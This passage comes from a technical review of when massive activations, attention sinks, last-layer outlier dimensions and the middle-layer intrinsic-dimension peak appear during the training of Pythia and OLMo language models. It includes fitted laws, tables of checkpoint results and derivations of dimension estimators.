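With made-up values of t0 = 1 and γ = 0.0001 per step, a layer with λ = 0.1 would peak at an x of about 5.7, or step 47,000. A layer with λ = 0.02 would peak at an x of about 17.5, or about step 165,000, after Pythia's training has ended. The second layer would seem to climb without limit, although it follows the same law. For such a layer, K is an extrapolation, because no checkpoint shows the ratio settling.

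The law fits well, with a mean R² of 0.984 over all layers, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the curves are smooth and the law has five adjustable parameters, which makes a good fit easier to get. A simpler curve with three parameters, which the team also tried, averages about 0.91 over the nine sizes. One of the team's tables lists the law's lowest average, 0.931, for Pythia-14M, while another lists it for Pythia-160M. The second table has nearly the same nine numbers, but apparently in alphabetical order by model name, so its size labels are probably wrong.

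Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the five parameters from a model's architecture. They trained standard regression models on features such as a layer's relative depth and the ratio of attention heads to model width, and held back a fifth of the layers for testing.

| Parameter | What it sets | Best R² on held-back layers |
|---|---|---|
| K | level at which the ratio settles | 0.847 |
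| λ | strength of the damping | 0.664 |
| A | height of the rise | 0.476 |
| t0 | starting point of the clock | 0.447 |
| γ | speed of the clock | 0.056 |

Architecture predicts the level of the ratio fairly well but its timing very poorly, because t_peak depends strongly on γ. Even the result for K needs some caution. The 188 layers come from only nine models, so unless the team held out whole models, they tested the regression on layers from models whose other layers they had used to fit it. The strongest predictor of K was the number of heads per coordinate, and fewer heads per coordinate went with higher ratios. In Pythia, that number varies with model size, so the data cannot separate their effects.

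### Which coordinates become extreme?

The law describes one number per layer, but not which coordinate holds the largest value. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos tracked individual coordinates, which they call channels, at the attention-sink token.

In Pythia-410M, the three channels that are largest at the end of training are already the top three from about step 4,000. The rest of the order is less settled, as ranks at step 8,000 correlate only moderately with final ranks (about 0.5 to 0.7), and the channel that had stayed in fourth place later collapsed.

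The researchers distinguish two ways the largest values can stand out. *Separation* is the largest value divided by the median. *Isolation* is the largest ratio between a value and the next one down, among the fifteen largest values. If the top values are 50, 48, 45, 3 and 2.9, and the rest decline gradually, isolation is 45/3, or 15. In Pythia-410M, separation largely settled by about step 10,000. Isolation started near 1, meaning there was no gap, and was still growing at the end of training, when it reached about 17.

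The model first develops large values and then, over a much longer period, concentrates them in a few channels. At step 16,000, the three channels that would end up largest accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared norm. By the end of training they accounted for 99%, as channels in the middle ranks shrank at different times. The top channels gained about 2.9 times as much squared norm as the others lost, so the change was not just a transfer from one group to the other.

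Separation settles early, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that the ratio in middle layers climbs until the end of training. The two findings may still describe the same curve, because a logarithm flattens quickly. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also took the median over every token in the text, whereas the later study took it over the sink token alone.

Which channels become extreme depends on the random seed. The top three in the standard Pythia-410M are channels 357, 130 and 966. In one rerun with a new seed they are 110, 345 and 27, and in another 424, 584 and 216, so no two of these runs share a channel. We would expect this if every channel were equally likely to become extreme, since two random sets of three out of 1,024 share a member less than 1% of the time. The number of extreme channels, the layer in which they arise and the position of the sink token also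 vary between seeds. A comparison of Pythia with OLMo can therefore use the size and timing of the extremes, but not their channel numbers, which don't correspond between runs.

The three leading channels are partly redundant. At step 16,000, removing any one of them lowered average attention to the first token by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

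### Weight decay and the peak

The researchers could not alter Pythia's training, so they trained a small model with 51 million parameters and 8 layers for 40,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens. They then continued training twice from a checkpoint near the peak, using the same data in the same order, once with weight decay and once without.

Without weight decay, the median absolute value at the sink token kept rising. With weight decay, it fell over the same period, by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate followed its usual decline. Weight decay therefore caused the vector's general scale to start falling, and the declining learning rate made the fall steeper. The evidence that weight decay had the same effect on the massive activation is weaker, because the activation's size was noisier and, at a constant learning rate, levelled off instead of falling.

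The second experiment compared weight decay strengths, μ, of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. (The study calls this strength λ, but λ already has another meaning in the law above.) Each doubling of μ made the massive activation peak earlier by a roughly constant number of steps. Stronger decay also lowered the peak. Its height was roughly proportional to μ^(−1/2), so quadrupling μ roughly halved it. With no weight decay, the activation did not peak during the run.

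To explain this scaling, the researchers consider the *writer weights* of a channel, the rows of the attention and MLP output matrices that write to it. Let w be the list of these weights and |w| its length, and assume that the size m of the activation is proportional to |w|. The optimiser, AdamW, updates the weights as follows:

w_(t+1) = w_t − η(g + μw_t)

η is the learning rate. The vector g is the *preconditioned* gradient, which AdamW computes by averaging recent gradients and dividing each entry by its typical recent size. A small gradient that keeps pointing the same way can therefore produce a large update.

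Squaring both sides and dropping the terms in η² gives the change in squared length:

|w_(t+1)|² − |w_t|² ≈ −2η(⟨w, g⟩ + μ|w_t|²)

The inner product ⟨w, g⟩ is negative when the gradient step lengthens w. Define the growth drive as G = −⟨w, g⟩/|w|². The weights then lengthen while G is greater than μ, shrink while it is smaller, and stop growing when

G = μ

This gives the condition for a peak but not its height. For that, the researchers assume that the total push on the weights, |w|G, is proportional to some power of the activation's size, m^q. At the peak, |w|G equals μ|w|. Since |w| is proportional to m, m^q must be proportional to μm, and so

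m_peak ∝ μ^(−1/(1−q))

The measured exponent of about −1/2 implies that q = −1, so the push weakens in inverse proportion to the size of the activation. With q = −1, |w| should also grow as the square root of the training step while decay is negligible, and the writer weights did grow that way before the peak.

Neither result is specific to this explanation. Updates of constant length at right angles to the weights also produce square-root growth, as in the argument for T5. Keeping the η² term and balancing it against weight decay again gives a final length proportional to μ^(−1/2). Better evidence for the explanation comes from the researchers' direct measurement of the drive, which was about equal to the decay at the peak.

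In Pythia-410M, where μ is 0.01, the raw gradients on the writer weights of large channels gave a drive of only about 0.0001, far too little to offset the decay. After preconditioning, the drive exceeded 0.01 on large channels but stayed near zero on randomly chosen ones. The optimiser's rescaling of gradients therefore seems essential to keeping these channels large.

Further experiments suggest that training regulates the overall size of the sink token rather than the size of one particular channel. When the researchers erased the largest channel in the 51-million-parameter model, it grew back with further training, and when they doubled it, it shrank again. They then compared doubling that channel with enlarging the top sixteen channels enough to raise the token's RMS by the same amount. Within 300 steps, training removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second. Long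 vectors weaken the gradients that flow back through them, and this effect also depended on the token's total RMS, regardless of which channels made it large.

It is doubtful that this applies to a fully trained Pythia. In the small model, many channels are of similar size, and removing the largest changes the token's RMS by only about 5%. By the end of Pythia-410M's training, three channels account for nearly all of the vector's magnitude, so there are no other channels of similar size to compare them with.

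Weight decay also does not seem necessary for the onset. Gu and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models with eight strengths of weight decay, and 15% of heads became sinks even at zero. The share was 18% at a strength of 0.1 and 41% at 0.5. It was practically zero at 5.0, but that model had barely learned to predict text.

### Why the ratio can rise while the activation shrinks

In layer 5 of the 51-million-parameter model, the ratio of the largest activation to the median rose throughout training to about 400. The massive activation peaked near step 20,000 and then declined, but the median declined proportionally faster. For example, if the largest value dropped from 40 to 36 while the median dropped from 0.125 to 0.09, the ratio would rise from 320 to 400.

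The law of 2025 fits the ratio in this same layer with an R² of 0.999, so even a nearly perfect fit does not show whether the activation is growing. In a middle layer of Pythia where the ratio climbs until the end of training, the massive activations may have peaked long before. That would also reconcile the climb with Conjecture's finding that the largest raw values in the first Pythia release rose and then fell. Likewise, t_peak is the time when the ratio peaks, which may be much later than when the activation peaks.

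Other activations also decline in raw size. In layer 2 of the small model, all 98 sizeable channels rose and then fell, as did 382 of 398 in layer 5. Larger channels tended to peak later, though with a lot of scatter. Some had not peaked when training stopped, so we cannot see part of the pattern.

### What remains unexplained

The balance between growth and decay describes the activation's rise and peak but not its decline. At the standard weight decay of 0.1, the activation fell from about 45 to 37 because the activation per unit of writer weight dropped from 4.2 to 3.2. The researchers don't know why it dropped. Shrinking weights don't explain the decline, since the length of the writer weights grew from 10.8 to 11.5 over the same period. This growth also means that the balance condition holds only approximately, because G = μ is supposed to mark the point at which the weights stop growing.

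It is also unclear why some large channels keep their size while others collapse. In Pythia-410M, the two groups had overlapping growth drives, so although the drive distinguishes large channels from ordinary ones, it does not predict which large channels will last. One lasting channel even had a negative drive on text from outside the training data.

The researchers tested other explanations without success. Across reruns of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the number of lasting channels had about zero correlation with total sink attention, which is evidence against the idea that a fixed demand for attention to the sink determines how many channels last. Collapsing channels received gradients comparable in size to those of lasting channels, so a lack of gradient doesn't appear to explain their collapse. Early rank helps describe the outcome for the top three channels in Pythia-410M, but doesn't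 explain it.

### Attention sinks in OLMo

Most evidence on when sinks first appear comes from models outside the OLMo family. Gu and colleagues trained a LLaMA-style model with about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings, on text from the Pile. They counted a head as a sink if it put more than 30% of its attention on the first token, averaged over tokens. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, or after 1 to 2 billion tokens, which agrees well with the timing in Pythia. A lower learning rate delayed them.

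*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) is the most direct comparison of Pythia and OLMo. It covers Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B 0724 (a later version of the first-generation model) and OLMoE, a related model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu fed the models sequences of 256 mostly random tokens. A head counted as a sink if it gave the first token at least 30 times as much attention as other positions and no other attention pattern was stronger. This threshold is roughly a tenth of the head's attention, looser than Gu and colleagues' 30%.

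| Model | Source | Last checkpoint without sinks | First checkpoint with sinks | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | Xu | 1.1 billion tokens | 6.3 billion (11% of heads) | 46% at 80 billion, 58% at 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B 0724 | Xu | 52 billion | 117 billion (7%) | 70% at 264 billion, 81% at 1.35 trillion |
| OLMoE | Xu | none released early enough | 20 billion (4%) | 42% at 104 billion, 76% at 5.1 trillion |
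| LLaMA-style, 60M | Gu and colleagues | about 1 billion | about 2 billion | keeps rising |

Sinks became common in OLMo 1B only after at least eight times as many tokens as in Pythia-1B. The two models process about the same number of tokens per step, so the result is the same when measured in steps. The onset falls well inside the range of checkpoints that the OLMo team released, so the sparsity of early checkpoints is not a problem here. Xu mentions a first sink in layer 4 of OLMo 1B at 10 billion tokens, but the tables list none at 23 or 52 billion. A single head may have crossed the threshold briefly.

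The onsets are much closer as a share of the planned run, falling between 0.4% and 2.1% of training for Pythia and between 1.7% and 3.8% for OLMo. This may be a coincidence, because the planned length can affect early training only through the learning-rate schedule, and the learning rate has barely started to decline by then. Xu's results cannot show what delayed the sinks in OLMo, since there is only one run per model and the models differ in both data and architecture. The onset measured on random tokens may also differ from the onset on ordinary text.

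In all three models, sinks first spread in the middle layers, and layers 0 and 1 never developed any. Heads that became sinks remained sinks, so their number only grew. In Pythia-410M, however, the number of channels holding the extreme values kept falling. Both trends can occur together because many heads can read the same few channels.

There is less evidence from OLMo about massive activations themselves. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) followed the pretraining of OLMo 7B 0424, another version of the first generation. The residual norm of the first token grew linearly while its value vectors shrank. The paper explains the shrinking by a feedback loop, derived in a simplified one-layer model. A token with small value vectors can absorb attention without disturbing the prediction, so training directs more attention to it, and the extra attention shrinks its value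 vectors further.

Merrill's finding that typical norms fell in OLMo 7B 0724 is compatible with this. If the two versions behave alike, the first token's vector lengthened while most others shortened, and both changes widened the gap. The extremes that Merrill saw growing early were mostly in and just after the embedding layer, so they may be a different phenomenon from the sinks that Xu found spreading from the middle layers. Measuring the max-to-median ratio at the first token of OLMo 1B between steps 25,000 and 126,000 would show whether massive activations appeared with the sinks or were already present.

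## When do last-layer outlier dimensions appear?

In Pythia-12B, outlier dimensions become numerous in the last layer between steps 2,000 and 4,000. They seem to appear somewhat later than massive activations, which appear at around step 1,000 in the two smaller Pythia models with a known date. Removing the outlier dimensions from Pythia-12B barely lowers its accuracy at step 4,000, but by the end of training, removing them reduces its correct predictions by a fifth.

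### Extreme for most inputs

Nearly all the evidence on timing comes from Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They took 50,000 passages of 101 words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They gave each model the first 100 words of each passage and recorded the last-layer vector from which it predicts the next token. They called a value in these vectors extreme if its absolute value was in the top 1% across all coordinates and passages. A coordinate is an outlier dimension if its median value over the passages is extreme, which requires extreme values in at least half of them.

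By this criterion, the finished Pythia-12B has 36 outlier dimensions and OLMo-2-13B has 24, both out of 5,120 coordinates. Pythia-12B's outlier dimensions average about ten standard deviations above the mean absolute value. Massive activations are fewer and much larger than outlier dimensions, and they occur at only a few tokens, mostly in the middle layers. Macocco and colleagues found none in the last layer when they applied another team's test for them.

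Most of the last layer's outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers. The final normalisation may be part of the reason, because its learned gains and biases can enlarge particular coordinates. Macocco and colleagues multiply their last-layer vectors directly by the output matrix, so these vectors apparently come from after that normalisation, and comparing them with earlier layers may mix normalised and raw vectors. In Pythia-12B, 39 of the final normalisation's biases are unusually far from the average, and 20 of these belong to the 36 outlier dimensions, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. The last layer's MLP also boosts many of the same coordinates. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar effect at the start of LLaMA-13B, where the number of outlier channels rises sharply after the first normalisation.

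Earlier layers have their own persistently large coordinates, which *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls residual sinks. The next normalisation divides all coordinates by their root mean square, which a residual sink raises, so the other coordinates shrink. The normalisation then multiplies the sink by a tiny gain, in one case 0.006 where the average gain is 1, so the sink contributes little directly. In Pythia-12B's last layer, the gains and biases instead seem to enlarge many of the outlier dimensions.

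Residual sinks can occur without massive activations, as they do in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which gives each attention head a built-in sink. But the two can share a coordinate. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinate 1423 is large for most tokens and massive at the first token, whereas Sun and colleagues found no such overlap in LLaMA2.

### A constant push towards frequent words

Macocco and colleagues tested what the outlier dimensions do by setting them to zero in the fully trained models. Pythia-12B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, and OLMo-2-13B's fell from 52.1% to 41.0%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Pythia-12B also predicted 11,116 different tokens without its outlier dimensions, compared with 7,504 with them.

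When all dimensions except its 36 outliers were zeroed instead, Pythia-12B predicted only 195 different tokens and chose "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. It was still right 4.7% of the time, because "the" or "a" is the correct token in 7.5% of the passages.

The score, or logit, that a model gives to a candidate token t is a sum over coordinates:

logit_t = Σ c_i u_(t,i)

Here c_i is coordinate i of the last-layer vector, and u_(t,i) is the matching entry in the output matrix's row for token t. For frequent words such as "the", the 36 outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B contribute about as much to the sum as the other 5,084 coordinates together.

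This push remained when Pythia-12B predicted a rarer word, "States", in passages that Macocco and colleagues examined. The outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the score of "the", roughly as much as when "the" was the prediction, and added only a little to the score of "States". The model predicted "States" because the other coordinates favoured it strongly enough to outweigh the push.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the outlier dimensions add 5 to the score of "the" and 1 to the score of "States". If the other dimensions add 3 to "the" and 9 to "States", the model predicts "States", by 10 to 8. If they add 4 and 6 instead, it predicts "the", by 9 to 7. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero leaves the first prediction unchanged but changes the second to "States", which is how removing them produces rarer words.

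In OLMo-2-13B, the contributions are negative for both frequent and rarer words, but closer to zero for the frequent ones. This still favors frequent words, because only differences between scores affect the prediction.

The push varies somewhat with context. In Pythia-12B, the values of many outlier dimensions correlate with the frequency of the word the model predicts next.

In 2022, *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, by Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, also linked outliers to frequency, but in the opposite direction. It examined BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. In these models, the size of the outliers tracked the frequency of the input tokens. With the outliers removed, BERT tended to predict frequent words more often, not less. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and in the criterion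 for an outlier may explain the conflict.

### Models without this function

Five of the eight models that Macocco and colleagues tested use outlier dimensions in this way: Pythia-12B, OLMo-2-13B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-14B. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B do not. OPT-13B has only four outlier dimensions and Gemma-9B only six, and removing them lowers accuracy by 0.2 and 0.4 points respectively. These dimensions' contributions to each token's score roughly cancel out, even for the tokens they favour most. With only its outlier dimensions left, OPT-13B predicts "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 passages and is almost never right.

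StableLM-12B is a third exception. Removing its 23 outlier dimensions lowers accuracy by 19 points, but the model then predicts far fewer distinct tokens instead of more. The dimensions clearly matter in this model, but not because they push it towards frequent words.

Macocco and colleagues leave the cause of these exceptions open. One possible clue in their list of model configurations is that OPT-13B and Gemma-9B are the only two of the eight models that use the same matrix for input and output. A frequency bias in a shared matrix would also affect how the model represents its input, which might make the bias less likely to develop. Two models are too few to establish this, but the idea could be tested on the 1-billion-parameter model of the first OLMo generation, which also shares its matrix.

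### Present before they are useful

Macocco and colleagues repeated the count and removal of outlier dimensions at 15 points in Pythia-12B's training. The last column below is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Step | Outlier dimensions | Also in the final set | Accuracy, intact (%) | Accuracy without them (%) | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
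| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4 | 26.5 | −0.1 |
| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6 | 29.4 | 0.2 |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1 | 30.7 | 0.4 |
| 5,000 | 42 | 12 | 32.4 | 30.7 | 1.7 |
| 6,000 | 38 | 11 | 33.6 | 31.6 | 2.0 |
| 7,000 | 37 | 10 | 34.1 | 31.6 | 2.5 |
| 8,000 | 35 | 9 | 34.4 | 32.1 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 11 | 35.5 | 33.2 | 2.3 |
| 12,000 | 31 | 10 | 36.1 | 33.9 | 2.2 |
| 14,000 | 28 | 10 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 2.8 |
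| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6 | 34.3 | 3.3 |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1 | 35.7 | 5.4 |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 8.7 |

(Pythia has no checkpoint at step 500, so the first row is presumably step 512.)

The number of outlier dimensions rises from 1 at step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens) to 38 at step 4,000 (about 8 billion tokens), and peaks at 42 at step 5,000. The count at step 4,000 is already slightly higher than in the finished model, but removing those dimensions lowers the score by only 0.4 points. The 0.2-point change at step 3,000 is a net difference of about 100 passages out of 50,000, which could be noise. The first clear drop comes at step 5,000.

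After that, the count and the cost move in opposite directions. From step 5,000 to step 64,000 the number of outlier dimensions halves, while the cost of removing them triples. The cost per dimension therefore rises about sixfold, from 0.04 to 0.26 points. By the end of training it is 0.24, so the further increase in total cost goes with a larger number of dimensions. (This is only a rough guide, because the effects of removing several dimensions need not add up.)

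The model's growing dependence on the outlier dimensions also shows in how many different tokens it predicts. Removing these dimensions increases that number by 11% at step 4,000, 42% at step 64,000 and 48% at the end of training.

One likely reason that zeroing the outlier dimensions becomes increasingly harmful is that the rest of the model adapts to their push toward frequent words. The other coordinates learn to outweigh this push where necessary, and they continue to oppose it after the outlier dimensions are zeroed, so the model under-predicts frequent words. Replacing each outlier dimension with its average value would keep the average push and remove only its variation with context. Sun and colleagues ran this test on massive activations and found almost no harm. Macocco and colleagues don't report it for outlier dimensions, so we can't tell how much of the 8.7 points comes from losing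 the average push.

The set of outlier dimensions changes a lot during training. Of the 38 outlier dimensions at step 4,000, only 11 are in the final set of 36. This is still more overlap than chance would explain, since two unrelated sets of these sizes out of 5,120 coordinates would usually share none. Half of the final 36 did not qualify at step 64,000. The fall in the count after step 5,000 comes almost entirely from dimensions that don't last, whose number drops from 30 to 13 by step 16,000 and to 3 by step 64,000. By contrast, the three largest massive activations in Pythia-410M keep their coordinates from about step 4,000 onwards.

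The data have a long gap after step 16,000. The count could have fallen well below 21 before or after step 64,000, and the rise to 36 could have happened at any time in the second half of training.

### Frequent words come first

The preference for frequent words appears before the outlier dimensions do. At step 500, Pythia-12B predicts only 667 different tokens and overuses "the", "that", "and", "not", "a", "be" and "of". It has only one outlier dimension, and removing it changes almost nothing. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to favour frequent words by other means and later uses specialised dimensions for this, which leaves the other dimensions free to respond to context.

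The order of events fits this account, but the evidence that outlier dimensions take over from an earlier mechanism is indirect, and nobody has identified that mechanism. A group of coordinates that just miss the outlier criterion could already be producing the same effect at step 500, in which case the later change would be one of degree.

### How much depends on the 1% cut-off?

The criterion uses ranks, so one per cent of the values are classed as extreme at every checkpoint, including at initialisation. The onset is therefore the time when extreme values settle into the same coordinates for most inputs. The count alone does not show whether those values have grown, because doubling every value would leave it unchanged.

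The cut-off also limits how many outlier dimensions a model can have. Pythia-12B's 50,000 vectors contain 256 million values, of which 2.56 million are extreme. Each outlier dimension must have at least 25,000 extreme values, so at most 102 dimensions can qualify, or 51 if each is extreme for every passage. The peak of 42 is not far below 51, so a looser cut-off might give a higher peak, possibly at another step. With a cut-off of 0.1%, at most 10 dimensions could qualify, so the counts of 22 or more from step 3,000 to step 16,000 would be impossible.

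If onset means reaching a fixed number of outlier dimensions, loosening the cut-off can make it earlier but never later, because a looser cut-off can only add dimensions at a given checkpoint. With the cut-off at 1%, the required number matters little. Any minimum from 2 to 7 dimensions puts the onset at step 2,000, from 8 to 22 at step 3,000, and from 23 to 38 at step 4,000.

No one appears to have recomputed the Pythia-12B counts with another cut-off, so it is unclear whether the date would change. Somewhat reassuringly, researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, counted outlier dimensions in each layer of other models and got similar results over a wide range of cut-offs. But they used a different definition, counting any coordinate that is ever an outlier, and they compared layers rather than training steps. They also proposed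 kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, which needs no cut-off. Other researchers have since tracked it over Pythia's training.

This problem affects the removal experiment less at late checkpoints, where removal greatly harms performance, than at the start of training. With a looser cut-off, the experiment at step 500 would remove more coordinates and might then reduce the model's preference for frequent words.

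### No dated onset in OLMo

Macocco and colleagues also examined OLMo-2-13B during training, but its first public checkpoint already behaved like the finished model, so the outlier dimensions must have appeared earlier. No one has published a count that dates their appearance in any OLMo model.

Other studies of OLMo checkpoints start too late or measure something else. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) covers the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at steps 0, 471,000 and 1,413,814, so its first interval spans a third of pretraining. Gahtan and colleagues analysed the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but their earliest trained checkpoint is at 21 billion tokens, when Pythia-12B's count had already peaked and begun to fall. Merrill saw outliers growing in OLMo 7B 0724, but mainly in the earliest layers.

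Suitable OLMo checkpoints now exist, however. *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* describes a set that the Allen Institute for AI produced after the original training, with one checkpoint every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 37,000. The new run used the same architecture and starting weights as the official model, but was not identical to the original run. Pythia's checkpoints have the same spacing after step 1,000, and this was fine enough to show the rise in the 12-billion-parameter model. Anyone comparing the two models would need to express the counts as shares of the width, because a 1% cut-off allows at most 2% of a model's coordinates to qualify.

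## When does the intrinsic-dimension peak appear?

In Pythia, the middle-layer peak in intrinsic dimension seems to start forming around step 1,000, at about the same time as massive activations. The dimension falls sharply before then. Afterwards it rises at every layer, and the peak becomes more pronounced over many thousands of steps. No study has defined a criterion for the peak and used it to date when the peak appears, and nobody appears to have measured intrinsic dimension across OLMo's checkpoints.

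### Dimension from two distances

To measure intrinsic dimension at a layer, researchers typically run about 10,000 short texts through the model and keep the last token's vector from each, because only the last token can attend to the whole text. They then compare the distances from each vector to its nearest neighbours.

These distances indicate the dimension, d, because a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d. If points are evenly scattered, doubling a ball's radius makes it contain 4 times as many points in two dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in ten. So in a high-dimensional cloud, a point's second-nearest neighbour is usually only slightly further away than its nearest.

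The TwoNN estimator (short for "two nearest neighbours") uses just those two distances, r1 and r2, and their ratio μ = r2/r1. It assumes that the points are scattered at random, with constant density around each point out to its second neighbour. The ratio then exceeds any value m above 1 with probability m^(−d), so its probability density is d·μ^(−d−1). For N points, treated as independent, the log-likelihood of a dimension d is

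N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μ

This is highest where its derivative, N/d − Σ ln μ, is zero, which gives

d = N / Σ ln(r2/r1)

For five points with ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.05, 1.3 and 1.15, the natural logarithms of the ratios add up to about 0.729, so the estimate is 5/0.729, or about 6.9.

Five points are far too few in practice. The random error is roughly 1/√N of the estimate, which is 45% for five points and 1% for 10,000. The estimate is also usually too low in high dimensions, because even 10,000 points are sparse there and the density can change between a point and its second neighbour. Comparisons between layers are therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers.

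Scaling all the vectors at a layer by the same factor leaves every ratio of distances between them unchanged, so growth in the residual norm cannot create a peak by itself.

### Why the size of the neighbourhood matters

The estimated intrinsic dimension of a cloud of vectors depends on the scale at which it is measured. Similarly, a loosely wound ball of yarn is three-dimensional at the scale of its fibres, one-dimensional at the scale of a few centimetres, and three-dimensional again from across the room. Noise tends to inflate the estimate in very small neighbourhoods, while curvature and changes in density distort it in large ones. TwoNN uses the smallest possible neighbourhood, so it is the most exposed to noise.

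GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, lets the researcher choose the scale. It compares the distance to a point's 2k-th neighbour with the distance to its k-th neighbour. If the density is constant out to the further one, the ratio μ has the density

f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / (B(k,k) μ^(d(2k−1)+1))

The beta function B(k,k) serves here as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With k = 1, the formula reduces to TwoNN's. For larger k, there is no simple expression for the d with the highest likelihood, so software searches for it.

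In d dimensions, a ball that reaches a point's 2k-th nearest neighbour holds about twice as many points as one that reaches its k-th, so it has about twice the volume and its radius is about 2^(1/d) times as long. That ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in twenty.

To choose k, researchers compute the estimate for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and look for a range where it stays roughly constant. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) usually used k = 32, which compares the 32nd neighbour with the 64th. Halving or doubling k barely changed the paper's profiles for fully trained models.

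### The peak in finished models

Cheng's group studied five models with about 7 billion parameters: Pythia-6.9B, the first-generation OLMo-7B, OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. All have 32 layers and vectors with 4,096 coordinates. The group took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections (novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile) and recorded the last token's vector at every layer.

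The estimated dimensions were orders of magnitude below 4,096. In every model but OPT, a peak began at around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second peak near the end of the network, which was lower than the first except in OLMo, where the two were equally high. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) also found low dimensions in smaller models, at 1–3% of the number of coordinates.

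When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the same collections, the dimension stayed low at every layer, so the peak depends on coherent text and not just on a variety of words. They also trained small classifiers on each layer's vectors. Within the peak, these classifiers were close to their best accuracy at detecting swapped words and out-of-place nouns or verbs, but they got worse at recovering sentence length. In OPT, where the peak comes at a later layer, the improvement in detection also came at a later layer.

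Models whose peak began at an earlier layer tended to predict text better. The rank correlation between the starting layer and the prediction error was 0.65, but it was calculated from 15 combinations of model and text collection, with only five models. Cheng and colleagues call the starting layer the "onset" of the peak, meaning a position in the network rather than a time in training.

### A fall, then a rise

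*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) gives the most precise timing, using TwoNN on checkpoints of Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. Most of the texts were 17-word sentences built from a template with 12 slots, each with 50 possible words. In all three models, the intrinsic dimension fell sharply before about step 1,000, and then the layers' dimensions moved to new levels. Accuracy on standard language tests began to climb at about the same time. The transition also appeared on text from the Pile, on shuffled sentences and with other measures of dimension.

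A second result from the same experiment is more directly relevant to the peak. Lee and colleagues made versions of their dataset that tied neighbouring slots together, so that a sentence contained three independent choices instead of twelve. Early in training, the vectors had a higher dimension for the twelve-choice version than for the three-choice one, even when the words were shuffled. From around step 1,000, this difference nearly vanished for shuffled sentences but settled at about 25 for intact ones.

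So by step 1,000 the intrinsic dimension had begun to depend on whether the words formed a sentence. The peak in fully trained models depends on this too, so this early dependence is the best available evidence for when the peak starts to form. The evidence is indirect, because the dimension could become sensitive to word order before there is a peak across layers.

Cheng and colleagues measured Pythia-6.9B at steps 512, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000. They found that the dimension rose at all layers over training and that the profile became more peaked. They report no initial fall, but they could have missed one, because much of it may have happened before step 512 and a minimum near step 1,000 would lie between their first two checkpoints. A fall to a low point around step 1,000, followed by a long rise, would fit both sets of results.

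Cheng and colleagues raised the scale from k = 4 at step 512 to k = 32 at step 4,000 for the Pile and Wikipedia. Noise usually inflates estimates at small scales, so this change probably made the rise in intrinsic dimension between the two checkpoints look smaller than it was. The novels don't have this problem because k was 32 at both steps, but the main published curves average all three collections.

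### The peak settles at layer 13

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, followed the same size of Pythia more closely, applying GRIDE at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000. The dimension again grew at nearly all layers during training. The peak moved between layers before settling at layer 13. The architecture was the same at every checkpoint, so the position of the peak is learned.

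They compared these profiles with brain recordings from three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the model's vectors to the activity at each point in the brain and measured how well it predicted new recordings. By the end of training, layer 13 also gave the best predictions.

Across all layers and checkpoints, intrinsic dimension and brain prediction had a correlation of 0.94, but both grow during training, and any two growing quantities tend to correlate. The correlation across the layers of the finished model, which averaged 0.90, is better evidence that the two profiles have the same shape.

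The match may not extend to other kinds of brain data. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used vectors from image captions to predict activity in visual areas, and the layers that predicted it best came after the high-dimensional phase.

### Arithmetic prompts and other estimators

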